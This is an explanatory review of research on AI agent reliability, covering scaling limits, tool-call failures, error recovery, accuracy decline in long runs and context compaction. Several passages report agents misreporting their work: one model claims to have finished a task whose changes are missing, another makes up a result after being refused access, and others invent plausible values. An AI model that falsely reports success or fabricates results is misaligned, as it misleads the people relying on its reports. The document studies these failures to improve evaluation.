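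In the longer runs, whenever a model tried to finish, the harness prompted it to keep working until the context reached a set length. On search, the five models' average score rose from 14% at 64,000 tokens to 20% at 112,000, then fell to 19% at 128,000. On coding, it rose from 14% to 20% at 96,000 tokens, then fell to 15% at 128,000. On tool use, the average was highest in the shortest runs and fell from 45% to 37% in longer ones. On the reasoning tasks, with budgets of 128,000 to 192,000 tokens, only DeepSeek-V3.2 improved much.

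Li and colleagues call the length at which gains stop the scaling plateau. To find it, they compare each task's result at one length with its result at the next and estimate a lower confidence bound for the average gain. The plateau is the length beyond which no further increase gives a lower bound above zero. For Qwen3-235B on search, it was 112,000 tokens.

In longer runs, agents often failed to find answers they had found in shorter ones. Li and colleagues attribute this both to the accumulated history interfering with the model's reasoning and to chance, because the agent started afresh at each length and could take a different path. Summarising the context before each turn did not remove the decline. Feedback from GPT-5 raised scores, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on tool use still fell from 50% to 39% as its runs grew longer. These agents were forced to continue after trying to finish,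 so the results don't show that a higher effort setting would have the same effect.

Repeated attempts produced more correct answers, but the agents had trouble recognising them. The table shows the five models' average scores. For the last column, each model compared its four attempts two at a time and kept the one it judged better.

| Domain | One attempt correct | At least one of four correct | Attempt chosen by the model correct |
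|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 19% | 30% | 24% |
| Coding | 17% | 30% | 25% |
| Reasoning | 38% | 59% | 43% |
| Tool use | 52% | 66% | 52% |

On tool use, making four attempts and choosing among them was no better than making one. Li and colleagues call this shortfall the verification gap, and it persisted when they raised the number of attempts to 16 for two of the models. GPT-5 was generally worse at judging the attempts than the models that made them. Running the benchmark once with DeepSeek-V3.2 cost an estimated $247, while the parallel experiment cost an estimated $970.

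Repeated attempts are more useful when a program can check the result, since the harness then doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Each attempt also needs its own copy of the environment, because some actions, such as making a payment, can't be safely repeated the way drafting a report can.

### Acting too soon and thinking instead of looking

Extra reasoning can't supply a fact that the agent has never looked up. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) tested whether agents could identify the item a user was referring to in conversation. Among the stronger models, 70% to 92% of failures occurred before the right item had appeared in any search result. Once it had appeared, they selected it correctly 87% to 91% of the time. Several agents made little progress after their first few tool calls. Gemini 3 Flash searched more widely and did better overall than Claude Opus 4.7, which used fewer calls.

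Training may encourage agents to act too soon. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) put agents in text-based environments without a task and measured what share of the important places, objects and states they discovered. The small model Qwen3-4B found 28.5% on average, but only 18.8% after further training to complete tasks. Training that rewards only task completion does little to encourage exploration beyond what the current task requires.

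Agents can also keep gathering information in the wrong place. *Failing to Explore* (2026) gave models a fixed number of queries to find the best available option, and simple programmed strategies consistently beat the models. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B often settled early on a value that was only the best in its neighbourhood and spent most of its remaining queries nearby.

Models given the same task can retest too much or too little. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a limited number of noisy measurements in a simulated laboratory. Three used most of them to retest candidates they had already measured, while another, in one of the settings, trusted single readings that might have been lucky. Giving the models a list of untried candidates reduced the retesting and led two of them to much better final choices on real protein data. Here the agents needed a better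 record of their options more than longer reasoning.

### Exploration and exploitation errors

Telling these failures apart normally requires judging what the agent should have done. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with tasks in which a program can identify actions that no reasonable strategy would include. An agent moves around a grid it can see only one cell at a time. Some cells contain subtasks, and a subtask may require others to be completed first. The subtasks are named with meaningless codes, so knowledge from training doesn't help.

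At each step, the program works out which destinations would be useful:

- If no known subtask is ready to complete, the agent must explore cells it hasn't visited.
- If the final goal is ready, the agent must go there.
- If other subtasks are ready and the whole map is known, it must go to one of them.
- If subtasks are ready and parts of the map are still unknown, it may do either.

A move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any useful destination. That test alone would miss an agent that wanders back and forth between several destinations, since every move brings it closer to one of them. The program therefore also keeps a score for repetition since the agent last made progress:

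S = c + e + n

Here c is the number of closed loops in the agent's path, e is the number of crossings of the same connection beyond the second, and n is the number of visits to the same cell beyond the second. If the agent has several useful destinations, a move that raises S is an error even if it brings the agent closer to one of them. Errors count against exploration when the agent had to explore, against exploitation when it had to use what it knew, and against both when it could do either.

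In the expense task, an agent would make an exploration error if it reread old receipts while others remained unopened, and an exploitation error if it found the correct name of the missing file but didn't open it.

Across 13 models, the exploration error rate (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and the exploitation error rate for 0.6%. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly due to the design, because an agent that never finds the subtasks can't complete them. The result doesn't show that exploitation errors are harmless in other work.

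Models with the same success rate can also behave differently. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved every task, but in the second half of a run Opus tended to go straight to known destinations, while Gemini kept exploring on the way.

Small changes to the prompt and harness had large effects. Adding one sentence that told GPT-4.1 to prioritise exploration raised its success rate from 63% to 80%, while a sentence favouring exploitation instead lowered it to 50%. When the harness supplied an organised record of the map and subtasks, GPT-4.1's success rate reached 93%, and its successful runs averaged 66 steps, down from 93. A developer whose agent misses available information should try such changes before paying for more reasoning.

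### A worked trade-off

Suppose extra reasoning does improve each step of the expense task. At low effort, the model generates 100 reasoning tokens per step and gets 99% of steps right. At high effort, it generates 1,100 and gets 99.5% right. Each step also involves a 50-token tool call and an 850-token result, and the initial prompt has 5,000 tokens. The harness keeps all the reasoning in the context. Input costs 50 cents per million tokens, allowing for caching, and output costs 15 dollars per million. These figures are invented, and the totals leave out the agent's closing message.

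| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Success over 100 steps | 37% | 61% |
| Tokens generated | 15,000 | 115,000 |
| Input tokens over all queries | 5.45 million | 10.4 million |
| Context after the last step | 105,000 | 205,000 |
| Cost of the run | $2.95 | $6.93 |

High effort costs about $4 more, of which $1.50 is for generating the extra reasoning and about $2.48 is for sending it back at every later step. At 100 tokens per second, the extra reasoning also adds nearly 17 minutes to the run. If the model has a context window of 200,000 tokens, only the high-effort run needs compaction, which could remove the discrepancy found at line 17 from the context. The 61% estimate does not account for this possible loss.

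High effort prevents about 24 failures in every 100 runs, so the extra $4 per run is worth paying if fixing a failed run costs more than about $17. Having someone recheck 98 receipts would probably cost more than that. If a program can detect failed runs and they only need to be rerun, low effort is cheaper, at about $8 per successful run compared with $11.

A better option may be to reason at length only where it helps. If the whole improvement comes from ten difficult lines spread through the ledger, raising the effort on those alone adds about 40 cents and less than two minutes to the low-effort run. The context ends at 115,000 tokens, well within the window, and the success rate is still 61%. However, the harness must detect the difficult lines, and silent errors such as misread amounts produce no signal for it to detect.

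## Tool calling and recovery from failed calls

Unlike a misread amount, many mistakes with tools produce an error message, and the agent's response to it often decides whether the run succeeds.

### The parts of a tool call

For each tool, the harness gives the model a name, a description and a schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts and their types. The file-reading tool in the expense task might look like this:

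```json
{
  "name": "read_file",
  "description": "Return the text of a file, or an error message.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "path": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["path"]
  }
}
```

The model first has to decide whether it needs a tool at all. It can subtract 412 from 421 without one, but it can't know what a receipt says without opening it. It then chooses a tool and fills in the arguments. For a ledger line about a stay at the Hotel Adler in Bonn, a valid call would be:

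```json
{"name": "read_file", "arguments": {"path": "receipts/hotel_adler_bonn.txt"}}
```

This call fits the schema just as well, but it is wrong:

```json
{"name": "read_file", "arguments": {"path": "receipts/hotel_adler_berlin.txt"}}
```

The harness runs the call and returns a genuine receipt for a different stay. An agent that reads the city on the receipt can recover by opening the Bonn file, but one that looks only at the amount will report a discrepancy that doesn't exist.

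For the missing file at line 40, repeating the call would return the same error. A sensible recovery starts by listing the folder:

```json
{"name": "list_directory", "arguments": {"path": "receipts"}}
```

If one file has nearly the same name, the agent can open it and check the merchant and date before using the amount. If none does, it should report the receipt as missing.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, lists seven common errors in tool use. A harness can detect four of them by checking the call against the schema: an invented tool name, a wrong argument name, a wrong argument type and an invalid format. This check doesn't catch the other three, which are wrong argument values, missing calls and needless repeats. It also doesn't help when the user has left out information the tool needs. In one study the paper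 cites, models tended to invent a plausible value instead of asking for the real one.

### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

The best-known test of tool calling is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe in a paper of the same name. For single calls, a program parses the model's output into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the function's name from its arguments, and compares it with a reference answer. *UniACE* (2026) gives a version of the rules in which the name must match exactly, including capital letters. Some tests require several calls at once or a choice among several functions. In others, none of the available functions is relevant and the model should not make a call.

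This method gives the same score every time and, as *Notation Matters* (2026) points out, avoids the cost and inconsistency of using a language model as judge. But it can reject correct calls, and *Switchcraft* (2026) documents several cases. A reference answer might accept "New York" but not "New York City".

The leaderboard has moved towards longer tasks. In August 2024, Gorilla, the project that runs it, added functions contributed by companies, and in September it added tasks with several turns and steps. The current version, the fourth, also tests web search and memory.

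In the multi-turn tasks, the model works in a simulated environment, such as a file system or a travel booking service, and sees the result of each call before making the next. *Switchcraft* uses these tasks and counts a turn as correct if the environment ends in the same state as it would after the reference calls, and if the results of the model's calls include every result the reference calls return. The second condition matters for requests that only read data, since the environment stays the same whether or not the model looks anything up. *Switchcraft* starts every turn from the correct state, so its scores don't measure an agent's ability to repair mistakes from earlier turns.

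According to EvalScope, a benchmarking toolkit, web search and memory make up 40% of the fourth version's overall score and multi-turn tasks make up 30%. Two groups of single-call tests and a test for unnecessary calls make up 10% each. A model that scores 95% on those last three parts and 50% on the rest gets 63.5% overall. Perfect scores on the three would add only 1.5 points.

Leading models have little room to improve on single calls. Patil and colleagues found in 2025 that the best models excelled at them but struggled with memory, decisions that depend on changing circumstances, and long tasks. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) notes that a model can score near the maximum on one group of single-call tests while failing the multi-turn ones. Anyone using the leaderboard to choose a model for an agent should therefore compare the multi-turn and agentic scores separately.

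### Checking the outcome instead of the call

Matching calls against a reference works badly when a task has many correct solutions. For example, an agent can read the 98 receipts in any order and produce the right list. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring only what changed. The benchmark has 224 tasks in working copies of four office services: Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. A program records the full contents of the service's database before and after each run and calculates the difference.

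Each task comes with a list of required changes. In one task, the agent must delete a misfiled copy of a document and tag the correct copy, so the program checks for one deletion and one updated file. Any other change, except harmless ones such as updated timestamps, counts as a side effect and reduces the task's score to zero. An agent that makes eight of ten required changes and also deletes an unrelated file scores zero. τ-bench, a test of simulated customer service, also checks the final database but, according to Pysklo and colleagues, doesn't check for unrelated changes.

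Without documentation for the services, the nine models scored from 38.0 (Llama 4 Scout) to 88.1 (DeepSeek-V3.2) out of 100. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 49.3. Newer models have replaced most of the nine. The agents wrote short scripts to contact the services instead of making structured tool calls, so the scores depend more on choosing the right operation than on call format.

A state check catches false claims of success. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 used the wrong part of Box's interface, received empty responses and reported that it had finished. The required changes were missing, so the run failed. But a state check can't catch a wrong answer that the agent gives only in its closing message, so tasks that call for such an answer also need a check of that message.

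### What failed runs look like

A score shows how often an agent fails but not how. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read the full records of 900 runs by hand. They came from the KAMI benchmark and covered three models, Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1, with 30 runs of each of ten tasks per model. The tasks involved creating files, extracting lines from text, analysing spreadsheet data and querying databases. Four kinds of failure recurred:

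- Acting without checking. Granite guessed the names of database tables instead of looking them up.
- Replacing something missing with something plausible. When a company wasn't in the database, DeepSeek and Maverick sometimes used one with a similar name, although the correct answer was zero.
- Using irrelevant data. All three models sometimes multiplied order totals by a price from a table they didn't need. This caused all ten of DeepSeek's failures on one task.
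- Breaking down during execution. Granite left out a closing brace in a tool call and failed to fix it in 19 further attempts. Maverick often fell into endless repetition while correcting its own code.

Roig concludes that size alone doesn't predict reliability. The three models' overall scores rise with size, from 58.5% for Granite (32 billion parameters) to 74.6% for Maverick (400 billion) and 92.2% for DeepSeek V3.1 (671 billion). But the older DeepSeek V3, which is the same size as V3.1, scored only 59.4%, about the same as Granite. On a task with four data files, DeepSeek V3.1 succeeded in 20 of 30 runs, Maverick in 2 and Granite in 1. Roig attributes V3.1's advantage to its additional training for agent work, though its developer hasn't published enough about that training to confirm this.

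These models are now old, and Roig ran them without extended reasoning. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) sorts newer models' failed runs on business tasks by main cause. Problems with tools caused 79.9% of failures on average, including 97.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 96.4% for Claude Opus 5. This category includes runs where the model didn't recover from an error or an unsuccessful search, and sometimes carried on as if the action had worked. These are shares of each model's failures, not failure rates, so a model that rarely fails for other reasons will have a high share.

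The main cause of failure also depends on the task. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) tests agents on tasks with images, where factual errors caused 70 of Claude Opus 4.5's 132 failures. In 29 of the 70 it misidentified an object, and in 16 it misread detailed text. An agent working from scanned receipts could easily misread text in the same way. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of 558 runs on scientific tasks, Claude's errors were mostly misuse of tools, while GPT-5.4 made far fewer errors, mostly in its reasoning. Those runs averaged only three tool calls, so they offer few chances to observe recovery.

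Developers should therefore read failed runs from their own tasks. Roig had language models analyse the records, and the models' findings sounded convincing but didn't always hold up.

### Large tool catalogues

The descriptions of the 29 tools in KAMI took up slightly more than 2,000 tokens of the prompt, or about 70 each. At that rate, a thousand similar tools would take up about 70,000 tokens. Albayaydh and colleagues report that earlier benchmarks generally found more failures as the set of tools became larger and more varied.

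Pysklo and colleagues tested whether irrelevant documentation causes failures. They gave agents no documentation, documentation for the service they needed, or documentation for all four services (about 22,300 tokens). Compared with no documentation, the relevant documentation raised the task completion rate by 7.0 percentage points and the full set raised it by 6.8, so the extra text did little harm overall.

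The results were less favourable on Linear, a project management service. The score, which gives partial credit, rose by 1.7 points on average with the relevant documentation but fell by 4.0 with all the documentation. These averages are uncertain because models differed widely. Kimi K2 lost 13.4 points with all the documentation, and GPT-OSS-120B lost 14.9. Some companies connect far more than four services to an agent, so a catalogue with thousands of tools could have a larger effect.

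Documentation helped most with tools the models had probably not seen in training. Box introduced its Hubs feature in July 2025, after the training cutoff of most of the tested models. Relevant documentation raised scores by 19.0 points on Hub tasks, compared with 3.4 on other Box tasks. A model that does well with popular services may therefore need much more help with a company's internal tools. A developer can check this by testing the model on tasks that use some of those tools and comparing results when it has the full tool catalogue and when it has only the tools each task needs.

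### Misleading results and tools that fail during a run

A tool can also stop working partway through a run, or return a wrong result that looks normal. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) reports 1,920 trials on 24 multi-step tasks. Each trial had one such fault or none. The six models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, each with a reasoning and a non-reasoning version. The table shows how often agents treated the result as a problem and how often a run ended in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model.

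| Fault | Treated as a problem | Same final state |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Tool no longer available | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Argument renamed | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible but wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents usually noticed faults that came with an error message but missed about two in five wrong values. Even without faults, two runs by the same model often end in different states, so the baseline for matching final states is 63.3%, not 100%. Against that baseline, only the loss of a tool clearly reduced recovery.

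The 60.4% for wrong values is falsely reassuring because, as Kraishan points out, a wrong value that an agent only reads affects its report, not the environment. In the expense task, the ledger would stay unchanged but the list of discrepancies would be wrong.

Extended reasoning didn't improve recovery. The reasoning versions noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the non-reasoning versions, though they changed their next action 10.4 points more often. This comparison covered three pairs of mostly older models, so the result may not apply to today's leading ones. Telling Claude Haiku 4.5 to check every result made no measurable difference either. A more dependable safeguard is to have the harness check values before they reach the model. In the expense task, a program could confirm that each receipt's merchant and date match the ledger line.

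### Retrying, correcting or stopping

The right action after an error message depends on the cause of the error. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of error: temporary ones, such as an overloaded service; ones the agent can correct, such as an empty argument; and ones it can't, such as a lack of permission. The agent should repeat the call in the first case, change it in the second, and stop and tell the user in the third.

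Without help, models often fail to repeat a tool call after a temporary error. When the harness returned the error in the usual way, as the result of the tool call, five of six models repeated the call at most 37% of the time. Adding a sentence that told the model what to do helped, and it usually helped more when placed in a new message after the failed call than in the tool result.

Deleting the failed call from the conversation could do harm. Llama 3.3 70B normally stopped after 95% of errors it couldn't fix, but it stopped after only 2% when the harness deleted the call and put guidance in an earlier message. When the harness kept the call and put the same guidance in a new message, the model stopped every time.

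Woo and colleagues then built this method into the software that runs the model. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberate tool failures, it raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. In a small coding test where a data service refused access, Qwen3-32B reported the problem in all six runs with the method, compared with three of six without it, when it made up a result in the other three. But the method had no measurable effect on Kraishan's tasks, and the software gave the correct guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. Tools that state the kind of error would remove much of this guesswork.

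Other evidence suggests that agents often fail because they misjudge the cause of an error. In *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), a brief hint explaining the fault turned most failures into successes.

Retrying every failed call can look effective when it isn't, because an agent that does this will pass a test whose errors disappear by the next call (*Bench2Robust*, 2026). On *Agent-Diff*, where agents waited and retried in only 0.3% of runs, repeating the same call predicted failure for eight of the nine models, and looking up the correct value predicted success for eight. A useful test therefore includes errors that persist as well as errors that go away.

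Retrying can also cause damage. *UndoBench* (2026) tests faults that occur before a change, during it, and after it but before the agent receives confirmation. Reading a receipt twice is harmless, but if the agent also paid expense claims, a timeout could mean that the payment failed, or that it went through but the confirmation was lost. A second attempt might pay the employee twice, so the agent should check the payment's status first, unless the payment service reliably rejects duplicates.

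### Finding the source of a failure

The software running a model can cause failed calls that look like the model's fault. In some of Woo and colleagues' comparisons, the software running Llama 3.1 8B couldn't read its tool calls or rejected conversations that contained several calls. The model reached the required final state in 34% to 41% of runs with that software, and in 81% to 85% with software that handled the calls properly.

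Harness rules can cause similar confusion. KAMI allowed only one tool call at a time, but its designers accidentally left this rule out of the prompt. Llama 4 Maverick often tried several calls at once and learned the limit from the error messages. The failed attempts used up some of the 20 model queries it was allowed.

Unclear instructions can also make a capable model look weak. Granite completed one database task in 13 of 30 runs, but in all 30 when told to inspect the database's structure first. On a harder task, DeepSeek V3.1's average success rate rose from 53% to 88% when the prompt also explained what to do about missing companies.

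To find the source of a failure, a developer can start with the model's raw output:

1. If the call fits the schema but the harness rejects or misreads it, the harness needs fixing.
2. If the harness works but the model chooses the wrong tool or argument, the developer can clarify the tool's description and run the same task again.
3. If the call is right but the agent handles an error badly, the developer can add a sentence naming the cause. If that solves the problem, better error messages may be enough.
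4. If the failure continues after these changes, and another model succeeds with the same tools and harness, the first model is the likely cause.

Each comparison needs repeated runs. Reproducing the same fault at the same point also helps. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) does this with simulated tools that behave identically in every run.

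## How accuracy falls as a run gets longer

An agent can do worse late in a run even when every tool works and the steps are equally hard. Long runs fail for three main reasons:

- Constant errors accumulate. The agent is as accurate at line 95 of the expense task as at line 5, but every line is another chance to make a mistake, as p^n describes.
- The model makes weaker use of a long context. Line 95 is harder than line 5 because the receipt it concerns is one of dozens in the prompt.
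- The model makes more mistakes when its context already contains some of its own. Researchers call this self-conditioning.

A tester can tell these three causes apart by giving the model line 95 on its own, then after 94 correctly handled lines, then after 94 lines that include mistakes. If accuracy is the same each time, errors are only accumulating. If accuracy drops after the correct lines, the long context is the cause. If it drops further after the lines with mistakes, self-conditioning is causing the additional drop.

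### The running-sum task

Sinha and colleagues ran this kind of test on a much simpler task. They wanted to measure how well models carry out a plan, so they supplied both the plan and the knowledge it required. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and replied with the new total.

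Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters were tested without extended reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

Models made almost no errors when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of numbers. Accuracy fell slowly when they received the numbers directly and only had to keep a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The difficulty therefore seems to be keeping track of a changing value while doing something else. Checking each expense claim separately avoids most of this difficulty, but keeping a running total of the discrepancies would not.

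Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies with invented ones, varying how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so an old error didn't automatically make a later turn wrong. Even with a fully correct history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start because of the long context. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more wrong totals, an effect called self-conditioning.

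Size helped with only one of these problems. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they were still less accurate when it contained mistakes. This may be because larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern their context contains, including a pattern of mistakes.

Extended reasoning removed self-conditioning in this task. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 however many of their earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is because the models' training rewarded correct results more than likely continuations, and because the harness removed reasoning from earlier turns, so the model started each turn fresh. Prompting Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not remove self-conditioning.

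The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even the largest models managed no more than six. With reasoning, the limit was 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. These figures date from September 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest. The test also differs from an agent's run, because the model received all the words at once.

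The running-sum task has only one correct plan and gives no credit for correcting a mistake, so it can't show how often self-conditioning affects real agents. For a rough estimate, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. About 48% of failures on simulated household tasks, 33% on web shopping and 20% on general research questions resembled self-conditioning. These judgments are subjective, and an agent may repeat a mistake because the same thing is hard for it each time.

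### Wrong answers and reasoning models

Later experiments show that mistakes in the context can still mislead reasoning models. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models problems in mathematics, science and code, along with one or two incorrect solutions, and told the models to check those solutions before writing their own. Most open models lost 10 to 20 percentage points of accuracy on the mathematics problems. On one set of competition problems, a single wrong solution reduced GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52% to 18% but GPT-5's only from 89% to 88%. On another set, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91% to 85%.

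Telling the models that the solution they had been shown was wrong did not restore their accuracy. In a number puzzle, their new answers were closer in structure to the wrong solution than the answers they gave without seeing it.

In the running-sum task, the Qwen3 models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, whereas Cheng and colleagues told models to examine the wrong solutions closely. An agent usually has to build on its earlier work, so it can't ignore its mistakes as easily as the Qwen3 models did. Extended reasoning therefore probably reduces self-conditioning in agents without eliminating it.

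Models also differ in how well their normal accuracy on a problem predicts their accuracy on it after mistakes. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared accuracy on the same spatial-reasoning problems with and without two wrong answers in the model's earlier replies. The correlation between the two was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13 for GPT-4.1. With the wrong answers in context, GPT-4.1 was therefore not much more likely to solve the problems it usually solved without them than to solve the others.

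### Long contexts in newer models

The best language models can now find information in a long text almost perfectly, which used to be a clear weakness. On a test that hides information in a million tokens of text, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and the earlier Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*. The software developer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra has since scored 96.3% on OpenAI's eight-item version of such a test, on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens.

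An agent also has to decide what to look for, combine what it finds and act on it. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested these skills with 15 kinds of office task, such as compiling an exam timetable from course pages and emails. The instructions stayed the same while the amount of data to read grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each model had 75 attempts at each length.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
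|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

Claude Opus 4.5 was well ahead on the shortest version, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on the two longest. In some failures, the agent clearly did not use the context. In one run, it read a machine's vibration level as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46.

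Weaker use of context explains only part of the decline. Tasks with more data also require more work, and the longest ones exceeded the context windows of Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, so the harness cut off the oldest text. All four models predate the recent gains in retrieval, so the accuracy of current models may fall less.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of context length. Nine models, most of them small or old, performed sequences of simple operations such as updating account balances. They received these one at a time with the full history, one at a time with a shortened history, or all in one prompt. Each doubling in the number of operations multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the full history and 0.67 with a single prompt, but by 0.50 with the shortened history.

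Mittal concludes that accuracy falls because of the number of steps, not the length of the context. The evidence doesn't settle this, because shortening the context also removed some of the model's earlier work. It does show that shortening the context can make performance worse.

### Ten models on short and long tasks

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) compared ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. It divided the tasks into four groups by the time a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, giving 23,392 completed runs.

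In the basic harness, the average success rate fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues call the pattern of success across the four groups a reliability decay curve. They also gave partial credit, using a graceful degradation score. Each task has three to six subtasks with weights that sum to 1, and the score is the total weight of the subtasks the agent completes correctly. For example, an agent that identifies the cause of a software fault (0.25) and fixes it (0.35) but fails the remaining subtasks scores 0.60.

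| Domain | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 to 120 minutes | Over 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Accuracy on document processing hardly declined as tasks got longer, partly because the time a person needs is a poor measure of an agent's workload. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same duration. The decline doesn't show that agents became less accurate within a run, because the longer tasks were different from the shorter ones. The harness also stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens, which may have ended some long runs that would have succeeded.

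Results on short tasks did not reliably predict results on long ones. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B succeeded about equally often on the shortest tasks (75.8% and 74.7%), but on the longest, Qwen3 fell to 34.3% and Llama only to 54.5%. GLM-4.5 Air fell from 94.9% to 66.7%, while three models that scored within two points of it on the shortest tasks stayed at about 80% or higher on the longest.

The study also reports a variance amplification factor, which is less informative. It divides the variance of success on the two longer groups by the variance on the two shorter ones. The four strongest models scored between 2.4 and 2.6 and the rest below 1.3, which Khanal and colleagues interpret as a sign of capability. But variance is highest when the success rate is near 50%, so the factor largely reflects the success rates. MiniMax M2.5's rate fell from 93.9% to 83.2%, and that change alone would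 give a factor of about 2.4, close to the reported 2.6.

The second harness gave agents a scratchpad for notes, which it added to the prompt at every step. On the two longer groups, this lowered the partial-credit score by 0.14 for Kimi K2.5, 0.13 for Mistral Small 3.2 and 0.06 to 0.08 for two other models. The scores of the remaining six changed by 0.03 or less, and none improved. Khanal and colleagues think that writing notes used up steps and that the growing scratchpad took up context.

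Giving agents a tool for saving notes to files and reading them back when needed may help some models. When Zeng and colleagues tested this with 128,000 tokens of data, the tool raised Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 21.3% to 30.7% and GPT-5.2's from 38.7% to 44.0%, but lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's from 10.7% to 8.0%. Each model made only 75 attempts with the tool and 75 without, so all three changes could be due to chance.

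### The entropy measure of "meltdown"

Khanal and colleagues use "meltdown" for the point at which an agent stops making coherent progress and starts repeating calls, contradicting itself or inventing results. They try to detect it from the variety of tools in the last five calls, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the five calls that went to tool i. If an agent lists a folder once, reads two files, searches the web once and writes one file, the shares are 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. The file reads contribute 0.53 bits and the other three tools 0.46 each, so H is 1.92 bits. By this measure, a meltdown occurs when H exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five calls earlier.

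| Last five calls | Entropy in bits | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Read, read, read, read, read | 0 | No |
| Read, search, read, search, read | 0.97 | No |
| Read, read, search, search, write | 1.52 | No |
| List, read, read, search, write | 1.92 | Yes |
| List, read, search, run, write | 2.32 | Yes |

An agent must therefore use at least four different tools in five calls to exceed the threshold. An agent that keeps repeating the same call has an entropy of zero, and one that alternates between two tools never exceeds 0.97, so the measure misses loops that Khanal and colleagues count as meltdown. Their harness separately stops a run when the same call with the same arguments occurs three times within six steps. An agent that keeps changing the arguments slightly can avoid both checks.

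The measure can also flag runs in which nothing has gone wrong. An agent that lists a folder, reads two files, looks something up and writes its answer may be doing exactly what the task requires. This casts doubt on the finding, which Khanal and colleagues call a paradox, that some of the best models melt down most often. On the longest tasks, the measure flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, but none from several weaker models. The researchers attribute this to ambitious strategies that go wrong. A simpler possibility is that the measure flags stronger models because they use a wider variety of tools.

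### What compaction preserves

Compaction can relieve an overloaded context, but a bad summary can make an agent fail a task it could otherwise solve. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs. Partway through a successful run, one of 12 models replaced the history with a summary about a tenth as long, and the original agent continued from there. The agent completed 56.7% of tasks on average across the 12 models, 59.5% with summaries by GPT-5.6 Sol and 68.5% with those by Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12.

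These figures probably exaggerate the usual loss. The average coding run was only 8,800 tokens, so a normal harness would not have compacted it. A summary made a quarter of the way through had only about 230 tokens. The agent was also limited to the number of actions left in the original run, so a small detour could make it fail.

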